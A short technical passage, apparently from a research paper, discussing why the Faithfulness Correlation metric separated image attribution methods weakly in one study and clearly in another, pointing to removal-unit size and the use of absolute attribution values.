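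Faithfulness Correlation hardly separated the methods when Nishankar and colleagues removed 224 scattered pixels at a time, about 0.4% of the image, using 20 random sets for each of 1,000 images. Šula removed sets of 20 patches, covering 10% of a medical image, and the metric clearly separated two versions of one method. Twenty draws give a noisy score for one image, but an average over 1,000 images should have a standard error of only about 0.007. The weak separation is therefore probably due more to the size of the removed units than to the number of draws. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring, so the metric could not test whether a map had correctly marked some pixels as evidence against the class.
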